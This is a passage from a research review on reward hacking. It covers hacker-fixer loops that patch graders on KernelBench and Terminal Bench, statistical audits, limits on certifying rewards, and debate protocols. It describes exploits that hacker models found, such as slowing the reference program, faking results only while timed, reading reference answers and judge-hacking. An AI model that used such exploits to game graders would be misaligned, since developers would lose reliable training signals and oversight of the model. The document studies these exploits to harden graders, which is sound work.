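Each KernelBench task is to write a program that runs on a graphics processor, and the reward is how much faster the program runs than a reference version. All 100 tasks in the experiment started with the same grading code, so Zhong and colleagues tested the patched grader from only one of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro made 133 attempts to use 15 published exploits, and each attacking model made 49 attempts with no hints. An attack succeeded if the grader reported a speed-up of at least 12 times.

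The table also gives the share of honest solutions that each version of the grader accepted. The "relaxed" versions include a correction made after the loop ended.

| Grader | Published exploits (Gemini) | Unhinted attacks (Gemini; Opus) | Honest solutions accepted (Gemini; Opus) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 76%; 61% | 98%; 90% |
| Round 5 | 5% | 0%; 2% | 0%; 0% |
| Round 5, relaxed | 41% | 61%; 2% | 98%; 92% |
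| Round 13 | 0% | 0%; 0% | 0%; 0% |
| Round 13, relaxed | 0% | 0%; 0% | 98%; 92% |

The main result, a fall from 62% to 0%, is correct, but the loop's final grader also rejected every honest solution. To save computation, the researchers had used a fixed reference solution as the solver in this experiment. The reference solution never called a standard function that many honest solutions need, so it kept passing after the patches disabled that function. When the researchers later showed the fixer an honest solution that had failed, the fixer relaxed two rules.

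The same relaxation let 61% of Gemini's unhinted attacks back in at round 5 and none at round 13. The round-5 version's earlier zero had therefore depended on rules that no honest solution could satisfy.

One fixer had corrected most of the fault in round 11, when the grader accepted 94% of Gemini's honest solutions. Over the next two rounds, the loop imported the old rule from the shared pool and overwrote the correction. So code can lose a repair too, though anyone can see when it happened by comparing the versions.

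The final success rates of zero are good evidence that the published exploits no longer work, but weaker evidence that the grader is sound. With no successes in 49 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 6%. The researchers generated the attacks once and rescored them with every version of the grader. They argue that this is fair because the attackers saw neither the grader's code nor its verdicts. But a policy in training gets a reward for each attempt and can adapt to it, so rescoring saved attacks is closer to running a regression suite than to training a new attacker.

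The hacker inside the loop was still finding new exploits when the researchers stopped the run after about 24 hours. It had access to the grader's code, which the outside attackers didn't. In one exploit, it slowed down the reference program instead of speeding up its own, and the grader reported a speed-up of 93,862 times. The hackers used this kind of exploit twice on that task, but it appeared in none of the 49 attempts without access to the code.

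When the loop ran without source access or the shared pool, the grader was declared robust at round 2, but Opus's unhinted attacks still succeeded 61% of the time, the same rate as against the original grader. Three failed attempts are a weak stopping rule, because a hacker that finds an exploit on 30% of attempts will fail three times in a row about 34% of the time.

### Many more routes on Terminal Bench

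The loop made less progress on 77 Terminal Bench tasks, where the graders have less in common. The success rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro's attacks fell from 39% to 17% without hints, and from 50% to 39% when it attempted eight published exploits. At least one of the eight still succeeded on 92% of the tasks.

Patching sometimes made published exploits more effective. When the hacker couldn't see the grader's code but fixers still shared patches, the success rate of these exploits rose from 42.9% to 50.7%, not counting passes that a judge considered honest. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the patches added new mechanisms that the exploits could take over, while the hacker never tried the exploits itself.

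Some tasks can't be fixed by patching their tests. One requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but from inside the test environment, this looks the same as ordinary deletion. The developers would have to redesign the environment.

### Giving the weaker model more rounds

In the October study, Zeng and colleagues moved each grader into a separate container before they started patching. They copied in only a listed set of files from the policy's workspace, so the policy could no longer tamper directly with the grader's tools. The hacker could read the grader's code in every round, and the fixer could both edit the tests and shorten the list of copied files.

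GPT-5.6 Luna hacked and fixed the graders for 102 Terminal Bench tasks. Stronger models then attacked saved versions of the graders, three times per task under each condition. GPT-5.6 Sol judged whether each pass was a real exploit. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5 as shares of all attempts.

| Repair rounds | Unhinted attacks | With published exploits as hints | With the grader's code | Honest attempts accepted |
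|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| 0 (separate container) | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| 2 | 18.3% | 10.5% | 76.8% | 92.8% |
| 5 | 13.1% | 7.2% | 72.9% | 91.8% |
| 10 | 12.7% | 7.2% | 67.0% | 91.5% |
| 15 | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

Extra rounds by a weak model made the graders harder for a stronger model to exploit, though the gains shrank. The success rate of attackers who couldn't see the grader's code barely changed after round 5, which could look like convergence. Access to the code revealed further improvement, with the success rate falling from 72.9% to 63.1%, but these attacks still succeeded at least once on 71.6% of tasks after the last round. Most of the graders were therefore still exploitable, though attackers usually failed to find the exploit without seeing the code.

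The contrast was starker when Zeng and colleagues hardened 53 KernelBench tasks, using GPT-5.6 Terra as hacker and fixer. Opus 5 never succeeded without the code, even with hints, but with the code it succeeded on 81.1% of attempts and 88.7% of tasks. Most tasks can therefore be exploitable even when attackers without the code never succeed. The June experiment used different graders, so this result doesn't prove that those were exploitable.

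In one of these tasks, the loop stopped too early. The hacker first tampered with the reference answers, then found ways to read them, altered the reference program, returned worthless results only while the timer was running, and finally reused a stored result. The fixer blocked each exploit in turn. The hacker's next three attempts failed, so the loop labelled the grader robust. Opus 5 then found another exploit, which moved the work to a part of the computer the timer didn't measure.

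The study compared repeated rounds with a single large repair, in which the hacker collected up to 15 successful attacks on each unpatched grader and the fixer then patched the grader against all of them at once. When both methods checked that honest solutions still passed, Opus 5's attacks with the code succeeded 83.3% of the time after the single repair and 63.1% after 15 rounds. Some of the advantage of repeated rounds could come from spending more, because the full loop cost about $153 for 105 tasks and the single repair about $25.

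Across all three benchmarks, Opus 5 could initially exploit 295 tasks without hints. On 201 of them, all three of its unhinted attacks on the final grader failed. Three attempts per task are too few to show that those graders have no flaws Opus 5 could find.

### What the patches cost honest solutions

In the June experiment on Terminal Bench, the share of Gemini's honest attempts that passed fell from 76% to 65%. One patch required a program's calculations to match a reference closely. It blocked exploits that faked a result, but also rejected honest programs that used a slightly different, reasonable method.

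The share of honest solutions that a patched grader rejects can depend heavily on which model wrote them. In round 11 of the KernelBench run, the grader accepted 94% of Gemini's honest solutions but only 22% of Opus's, because the two models tended to use different programming interfaces. Developers who checked the patch with Gemini alone would have missed most of the false rejections.

Zeng and colleagues checked each patch in three ways. A reviewer looked for changes that weakened or distorted the task, the patched grader had to accept earlier honest solutions, and a new solver had to pass without help. They then repeated the experiment with some of the checks removed.

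| Checks on each patch | Honest attempts accepted | Successful attacks with the grader's code |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 91.2% | 63.1% |
| No replay of earlier solutions | 87.6% | 65.7% |
| No new solver | 91.5% | 73.2% |
| No review | 93.5% | 66.3% |
| None | 71.2% | 57.5% |

Without any checks, the graders were somewhat harder to exploit but rejected far more honest work. Removing the new solver didn't lower the average acceptance rate, but the solver caught faults that the replay missed. In one task, the patched grader accepted all 11 saved solutions, but the patch had left a file off the list of files copied to the grader. A new solver's honest program needed that file and failed, so the fixer added it to the list.

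The checks didn't transfer equally well to every benchmark. On SETA, a set of automatically generated command-line tasks, the pass rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest attempts fell from 92.5% to 84.5%.

If a patch rejected honest solutions, fewer honest attempts would pass during training, so any exploit the patch missed would get a larger advantage, as it would on harder problems. Training would also push the policy away from the honest methods that the patch rejected.

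### Auditing fresh attempts after a repair

For their three repairs, Luo and colleagues used ordinary attempts instead of instructing a model to cheat. After each patch, they replayed the recorded exploit, ran new attempts, and judged any passes by the same standard that had identified the original exploit. They distinguish closing one recorded route to protected information from closing every route that new attempts find. One of their patches closed only the recorded route, because it blocked a Git command but left a copy of the material elsewhere.

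A patch also has to change something the system uses. In one task, the fix that policies were supposed to write was in the project's Git history, and a configuration field gave its location. The software that ran the task ignored that field, so deleting it would have had no effect. Removing the fix from the history worked, and new attempts solved the task honestly.

In another task, three models found a robot's description online instead of reconstructing it from the supplied files. Because they used different websites, the researchers blocked all network access. Only one of nine new attempts then passed, and the judges considered it honest. The low pass rate could mean that the task is hard without the shortcut, or that the patch removed something honest solvers need. The one honest pass does show that the task is still possible. If no attempt passes honestly after a repair, Luo and colleagues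 treat the task as sealed but not yet ready for use.

None of the attempts on the final versions reached the protected material, but there were too few to rule out a leak. Ordinary attempts are also weak evidence about whether a policy that persistently tries to cheat could reach that material.

### A language-model judge inside a program

Some programmatic graders need a language model for part of the work. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which policies use simulated phone apps for tasks such as sending messages or booking cabs. The grader compares every action that changes something in the apps with a list of required actions. It checks that names and identifiers match exactly, and a language model judges free text against a rubric.

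On 450 human-labelled runs, 99% of those the grader accepted were correct, compared with 53% for a language model judging whole runs alone. Having the model judge only free text removed many errors. But the researchers still encountered "judge-hacking", and the part of the grader that checks the policy's actions includes safeguards against it. As the earlier experiments with learned graders showed, 99% precision on a fixed set of runs doesn't rule out an exploit that a policy could learn to repeat, so the safeguards need testing against a policy that trains on the grader's verdicts.

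### From patched benchmarks to training

Neither hacker-fixer study trained a policy against its hardened graders. Zhong and colleagues expect the loop to work well for training if the hacker and the policy come from the same generation of models, since they would tend to think of the same exploits. That is plausible for common exploits, but if a hacker finds an exploit on 1% of its attempts, three attempts will miss it 97% of the time. At the same rate, a policy that makes 16 attempts at the task in each of 100 training steps would succeed with the exploit about 16 times. Even a policy a tenth as likely to try it would probably succeed at least once, and training could then make the exploit more common.

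Some AI companies patch the environments they use for training. According to Luo and colleagues, Xiaomi's MiMo team uses a hacking agent to look for leaks in its training environments and then tightens access. DeepSeek found policies looking for answers through unintended routes during training and restricted their access to files and networks. These examples are closer to co-training than the benchmark studies are, but it is hard to tell how much the patches helped without a matching run in unpatched environments.

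Zeng and colleagues leave training to future work. A direct test would be to train copies of the same model on the original and hardened versions of a set of tasks, with several random seeds, and audit the passing attempts from both. Hardening cost about $1.45 per Terminal Bench task, so most of the expense would be training.

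## Can a robust reward be certified without a trusted oracle?

Certifying a reward requires a guarantee that no policy in a stated class can exploit the grader. Attacks, exploit suites and gold rewards can reveal flaws but can't guarantee that none remain. A short argument suggests that no test can give that guarantee without outside information about the truth.

### Two true rewards, one set of evidence

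In the example with four kinds of answer, the developers have fixed padding and flattery, the policy gives honest answers worth 0.7, and garbled answers still score 0.95. Suppose nobody has examined a garbled answer. It may be worthless, as the example has assumed so far, or it may be a correct argument in an unfamiliar notation, worth 0.95. The policy, the grader and every examined answer are the same in both cases, yet the largest hidden loss is 0.7 in the first and zero in the second. A procedure that uses only this evidence must give the same verdict in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them.

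The same argument supports the earlier result from *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the training record doesn't help detect wrongly accepted answers. The paper compares two runs with the same starting model, prompts, verifier and random choices. In one run every accepted answer is correct, and in the other some are wrong. At each step, the policy writes the same answer in both runs, the verifier returns the same verdict and training makes the same update, so the two records are identical.

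A correction based on the record alone also can't guarantee fewer wrong answers without losing correct ones. If the right and wrong answers were swapped but the record stayed the same, an update that had suppressed the wrong answers would suppress the right ones instead.

The paper holds the verifier fixed, but the step-by-step argument assumes only that each update depends on the record so far, so it also covers a grader that developers retrain on its own record. If they add outside labels, the two possible truths must agree on every labelled answer but can still differ on the rest.

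The argument is strongest if developers know nothing about the task. The paper acknowledges that knowledge of the task can rule out some possibilities about which answers are good. For example, a developer can tell without a label that a single colon isn't a proof, and one who assumes that similar answers have similar value can learn about many answers from one label. Evidence from samples is therefore still useful, but any certificate based on it also depends on assumptions about the answers nobody has checked.

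### When exploits spread

The same paper works out when exploits take up a growing share of the accepted answers. It assumes that the verifier accepts every correct answer and that training follows the exact gradient in continuous time. Let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of correct, exploiting and rejected answers, and let $q$ be the exploits' share of accepted answers. That share grows exactly when

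$$(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N)+q\,\lVert s_H-s_G\rVert^2>0.$$

The first term is positive if moving from rejected answers towards correct ones also tends to favour exploits over correct answers. It can also be negative, which holds exploits back. The second term is never negative and increases with $q$, so exploits that are already common tend to spread more easily.

In the simplest case, the policy responds to a single prompt, with one possible answer of each kind and a separate parameter for each answer. The condition is then that exploits are more common than correct answers. Solving the paper's equations for a policy that starts with 20% correct answers and 30% exploits gives the following trajectory.

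| Stage | Correct | Exploits | Rejected | Accepted by the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20.0% | 30.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Correct answers near their peak | 28.1% | 56.3% | 15.6% | 84.4% |
| Later | 18.5% | 80.2% | 1.3% | 98.7% |
| Later still | 9.7% | 90.1% | 0.2% | 99.8% |

The acceptance rate rises throughout, so it can't be used to tell when correct answers begin to decline. If the policy had started with 30% correct answers and 20% exploits, the same training would have ended with 90.1% correct. In a real network, answers share parameters, so the outcome doesn't depend only on the starting shares.

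The researchers also trained Qwen2-0.5B to replace digits according to a rule, using a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for those two digits. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

### How closely the grader must match the truth

A grader can rank every individual answer correctly and still be hackable under the strict definition. Suppose answers A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0, and the grader gives them proxy rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. A policy that always gives B has a true reward of 0.6 and a proxy reward of 0.5. A policy that gives A 55% of the time and C the rest of the time has a true reward and a proxy reward of 0.55. The second policy therefore has the higher proxy reward but the lower true reward.

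Skalse and colleagues' main theorem is that two useful rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order. It holds for any class of policies that contains an open set, not just the set of all stochastic policies. Roughly, such a class includes some policy together with every small change to that policy's probabilities. Restricting the class to policies that score close to the maximum, or to nearly deterministic policies, doesn't avoid the theorem, because those classes also contain open sets.

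The theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. Text of limited length meets these assumptions if the situation is defined as everything written so far. It is less clear that a particular network can make every small change to its probabilities, so the theorem may not cover the policies that training can reach.

For a finite set of policies, Skalse and colleagues proved that a useful unhackable proxy always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from their statement: the policies' visit counts (how often each policy is expected to take each action in each situation) must not all lie on a single line. The theorem is little help in certifying a grader because it shows only that such a proxy exists, and the developers' grader may not be one.

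Skalse and colleagues concede their definition may be too strict, and *Correlated Proxies* says it clearly is. The definition counts harmless disagreements, such as a very good policy that the grader underrates and training would never find. A hackable grader can also have a small hidden loss. In the example with A, B and C, the loss is only 0.1 for a policy that always gives B.

A bound on the grader's error limits the loss directly. If the grader's score is within $\varepsilon$ of the true reward on every answer, then for any policy $\pi'$ that scores at least as high as $\pi$,

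$$R(\pi')\ge G(\pi')-\varepsilon\ge G(\pi)-\varepsilon\ge R(\pi)-2\varepsilon.$$

The hidden loss is therefore at most $2\varepsilon$. To use this as a certificate, developers need an error bound that holds for every answer, including answers no policy has produced yet.

### What an audit can establish

An audit gives a much narrower guarantee. Developers freeze the policy, draw independent answers to prompts from a fixed distribution and have someone reliable check each one. If 1% of the answers were exploits, the chance of finding none in 299 would be $0.99^{299}$, or just under 5%. So 299 clean answers support a rate below 1% with 95% confidence. The same confidence requires 59 clean answers for a 5% limit and 2,995 for a 0.1% limit. If the audit finds one exploit, developers need 473 answers in all to support the 1% limit.

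Developers who audit after every round need larger samples. Across 20 independent audits at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one gives a false assurance can be as high as 64%. To keep that chance below 5%, each audit needs about 597 clean answers.

The bound also depends on how many exploits the checkers catch. If they miss a fifth, it rises from 1% to 1.25%. If the policy has learned to fool them, as one policy fooled its gold judge, a clean audit gives no bound on the true exploit rate.

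Even a perfect audit covers only the policy that produced the answers. Suppose an audit establishes that at most 1% of a policy's answers are exploits, and developers then draw 16 answers to each prompt and keep the one the grader scores highest. In the worst case, the grader scores exploits above all other answers, and about 15% of the kept answers are exploits. With 300 answers per prompt, the figure is 95%. Further training can go beyond this kind of selection because each update builds on earlier ones. The 1% bound no longer applies after such training, so developers have to audit again.

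Audits can also guide training. In the digit experiment, the researchers revealed the true verdict on some accepted answers and steered the policy away from the exploits they found. The policy got 97.2% of test answers right when they audited every accepted answer, and 95.2% when they audited a quarter. The paper's proof that this correction works requires the audits to cover every exploit the policy produces, but the second result suggests that partial coverage can be enough. Developers could estimate the effect of unaudited exploits by choosing which answers to audit at random, with known probabilities. If they audit a quarter of accepted answers, for example, they would count each exploit they find four times.

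### Certificates that cover more than a sample

Some certificates hold for every input in a stated set. For an image classifier, researchers can sometimes prove that no change to an image below a certain size will alter the predicted label. One method is to limit how fast the score can change. Suppose a grader's score changes by at most 2 per unit of distance between answers, and the pass mark is 0.5. An answer that scores 0.95 passes, and so does every answer within a distance of 0.225 from it.

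This guarantee is useful when the original verdict is right, because it means nobody can turn a rejected answer into an accepted one with a small edit. But if the answer scoring 0.95 is the worthless garbled one, the certificate proves only that the grader makes the same mistake on small edits of that answer. A policy can also write something completely different, which the certificate doesn't cover.

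Exact checkers avoid the problem of distance because they apply a rule to any answer. The remaining question is whether the rule captures the task, as with a proof checker. In an example from Wan and colleagues, a robot's gripper must close within 0.25 metres of a table. A checker can measure compliance exactly, but a robot that closes an empty gripper 0.1 metres away also complies. Some formal methods prove that a robot will stay safe on every possible path, but those proofs also assume that the sensors' estimates and the model of the robot's motion are accurate.

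Checking an answer can take far less computation than producing it. Multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices by the schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications. A checker can test a claimed product $C$ of matrices $A$ and $B$ by choosing a vector $v$ of random zeros and ones and comparing $A(Bv)$ with $Cv$. This takes about three million multiplications, and a wrong product passes at most half the time. The chance that a wrong product passes 20 checks, each with a new random vector, is below one in a million.

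This guarantee holds even if the matrix came from a policy trained for years to pass the test, provided the policy can't predict or influence the random vectors. A robust reward needs this kind of guarantee. The check works because a matrix product has an exact definition for every entry, but advice and research plans have no comparable definition.

### What the theory of debate proves

Debate aims to let a judge evaluate answers that the judge couldn't check alone. One debater defends an answer by breaking it into smaller claims, the other picks a claim to dispute, and they repeat this with the disputed claim until it is simple enough to judge. A disputed computation of a million steps needs 20 rounds of halving, after which the judge checks a single step.

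The first paper on debate, published in 2018, proved that this can work for every problem in PSPACE, as *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) recounts. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. When both debaters play perfectly, the one defending an answer wins exactly when the answer is right. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) studies how few bits of the debate a judge has to read to decide correctly.

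The 2018 proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. If their power is limited, a dishonest debater can hide an error where nobody can find it. For example, the dishonest debater could claim that a large number is prime when it is the product of two secret primes, then divide the possible factors into ranges and assert that no range contains one. A fast test can show that the number isn't prime, so both debaters know that one of these claims is false. But no known method finds the factors quickly, so the honest debater can't tell which claim to dispute. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

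*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the second debater's task. The first debater, the prover, breaks the answer into claims. The second, the estimator, gives the probability that each claim is true. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that claim, and human judgment settles the last round.

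Suppose one of 100 claims is false and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each claim a 1% chance of being false. Whichever claim the prover picks is almost certainly true, so the estimator is off by only one percentage point. The prover therefore gains very little, and the estimator no longer needs to find the false claim to win.

The main theorem has two parts. An honest prover can secure a minimum average payoff if it can answer every claim in its argument and the argument is stable. For any dishonest prover, some estimator can keep the prover's average payoff low while using only moderately more computation than the prover.

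An argument has stability $\rho$ if, whenever each supporting claim has at most a small chance $\epsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance $\rho\epsilon$ of being wrong. If two-thirds of studies support a drug and the conclusion is that a majority do, $\rho$ is about 4. If a conclusion needs all of 100 claims to be true, $\rho$ is 100. The protocol therefore tends to reject long chains of reasoning in which any broken link is fatal, even when they are correct. (The version of July 2026 corrects an error in an earlier preprint's main theorem, which came from a faulty definition of stability.)

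The theorem's conditions are demanding even with stable arguments. With $\rho=4$, claims nested five levels deep and an error parameter of 1%, it guarantees that the prover answers more than 95% of questions correctly at equilibrium. This guarantee requires that, on all but about one question in 410,000, the prover has a stable argument that it can fully answer. The honest prover's guaranteed payoff is only 1/4,096, while the final round alone can change the payoff by up to 1, so such a small signal could easily be lost in the noise of training.

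Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers can use the prover's average payoff to tell whether training has succeeded. This works only if the estimator is close to its best response, because a dishonest prover can also earn a high payoff against a poorly trained estimator. Interpreting a failed attack on a grader involves the same difficulty.

### A simpler protocol and its limit

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes some of these weaknesses. The first debater, Alice, breaks the answer into claims and says which are true. The second, Bob, measures how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those claims. If it is too sensitive, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, Bob picks a claim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that claim.

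Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion that needs a majority. If the conclusion is false, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a false one. If she had said that only 50 papers support it, one false claim could be enough to make the conclusion wrong, and Bob would have a 2% chance of finding it, so the rules reject such an argument.

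With $\rho=4$ and three levels of claims, each debate catches a false answer with probability at least 1/64. Running 191 debates raises this to 95%, whereas checking every claim in a tree with 99 branches at each level would take 970,299 checks. The guarantee holds for each question separately rather than on average, and honesty is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does. Neither protocol's proof shows that real networks will learn these strategies.

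Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this kind can do fundamentally better if it can only ask the human judge questions. For any checker that asks $m$ questions, there is another possible set of human judgments that reverses the correct answer but changes the checker's chance of accepting by at most $m/\rho^d$, where $d$ is the number of levels. With $\rho=4$ and $d=3$, ten questions change that chance by at most 16 percentage points. To be right 95% of the time under both sets of judgments, the checker needs at least 58 questions. This extends the argument from two true rewards by giving a minimum number of human judgments, which debate can reduce but not eliminate.

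### Biased judges and shared errors

All these proofs treat human judgment on simple questions as the truth, so debate can inherit human biases, such as a preference for flattery, just as a retrained grader can. Running more debates reduces the chance of missing a false claim but does not change the judge's bias.

The effect of debate on real judges is mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that in one condition, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.85% to 90.40% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.26% to 78.95%. The drop could be due to chance (p = 0.068). *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate can do better than advice from a single model when the debaters can quote a text the judge can't see. Earlier work found smaller gains in maths, coding and logic. These experiments mostly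 test judges on existing debaters, so they don't capture tricks debaters learn in training, such as the long critiques Kenton and colleagues had to limit.

In a prover-verifier game, a strong model, the prover, has to convince a weaker one, the verifier. Developers can train the verifier on problems with known answers, so that it learns to reject persuasive arguments for wrong answers. The prover is then rewarded for writing arguments that the verifier can follow. The method gives no guarantee on problems without known answers unless the verifier's skill carries over to them.

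Using several graders from different developers helps only to the extent that their errors differ, as with a panel of gold judges. Developers can measure how often the graders' errors overlap on answers known to be bad, but the result covers only the answers tested. Training a policy against all the graders rewards answers that fool them all, so answers that exploit a rare shared error could become most of what the policy writes.

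### When truth is costly, delayed or contested

Open-ended tasks are hard to certify for different reasons, and the reason determines what evidence developers can get.

For some tasks, experts can establish the truth, but only with a lot of work. Checking a social-science project might mean rerunning the analysis and finding out whether the policy tried hundreds of subgroups before reporting the most surprising one. Checking whether a robot succeeded may require a physical trial. Audits work for these tasks, but they can cover only a small number of cases. Thirty reviews that find no errors support an error rate below about 9.5%, which may be enough for a policy whose mistakes are easy to fix. Developers can make expert time go further by automatically checking the parts that have exact answers and reserving experts for the rest, as long as the experts also review a random sample of the answers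 that pass the automatic checks.

For other tasks, such as making a forecast or a treatment plan, it may take a year to find out whether the policy was right. If developers release a new policy every month, each result describes a policy that is about twelve versions old. They can keep the old policy in use while they wait, or test the new one on past questions whose outcomes they know. Past questions give faster results, but the policy may have seen the outcomes in its training data, and the future may differ from the past. Early signs, such as a patient's test results after a month, are another proxy that a policy could learn to exploit.

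Finally, people may disagree about what counts as a good answer even when they have all the facts. No expert review or later event will settle whether a eulogy should be funny. Developers can specify whose judgments count and how to combine them, for example by measuring the share of a particular group that prefers one answer to another. A random sample of 385 people estimates that share to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. Such estimates can certify that a grader predicts the group's preferences on the questions sampled. The same grader would fail for a group that preferred the opposite answers.
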